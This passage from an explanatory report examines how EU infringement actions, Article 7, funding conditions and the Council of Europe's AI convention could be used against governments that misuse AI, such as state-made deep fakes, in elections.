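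The other problem is that enforcement can be slow. Hungary adopted its law in June 2021, and the judgment came almost five years and two national elections later. Lobina and Martínez (2026) note that the judges delivered it within ten days of the election that removed Viktor Orbán. The Court of Justice can act faster through interim orders. In 2021, it ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day for failing to suspend a disciplinary body for judges. It could in theory order a government to stop a state-run campaign of deep fakes, but only if the Commission gathered the evidence and applied for the order in time.

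The political alternative to infringement actions is Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union, which lets the other governments suspend a country's voting rights. They must first agree unanimously that the country has seriously and persistently breached EU values. Parliament started the preliminary stage against Hungary in 2018, and years of hearings produced no sanction. Neither procedure can be used against platforms, other private parties or states outside the EU.

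Withholding EU money puts more immediate pressure on a government, but the Commission must also follow the law when it uses this power. In February 2026, Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta advised the Court of Justice to annul the Commission's decision to release billions of euros to Hungary, because the country had not completed the required judicial reforms (Star Tribune's *EU legal adviser says billions in funding for Hungary were wrongly released*). If the Commission can relax its conditions when it needs a government's cooperation, threatening to withhold money becomes much less effective.

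### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence deals more directly with governments that misuse AI. Under Article 5, parties must take measures that seek to prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions and processes. They must also seek to protect people's fair access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. This would cover both a ministry that produces deep fakes of opposition candidates and a state that ignores a foreign influence campaign.

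The convention applies to public authorities and to companies working for them. Each party can choose whether to apply the convention's duties directly to other companies or address the risks in another way. The convention does not apply to activities that protect national security, provided these respect international law and democratic institutions. A government might still try to use this exemption by presenting surveillance of its critics as security work.

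The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. Signing alone does not bind anyone to the full text. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, and this had not happened by the end of 2025. The Commission intends the EU to meet its obligations under the convention mainly through the AI Act.

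Even once in force, the convention would not give candidates a new court in which to bring a case. Parties report to a conference of the parties, which can make recommendations but cannot impose fines. Each party must set up independent oversight, but a government that already controls its media regulator could appoint a similarly loyal body for AI. A national judge could still use Article 5 to interpret an unclear election law, and citizens could cite it against a government that manipulated elections it had promised to protect.
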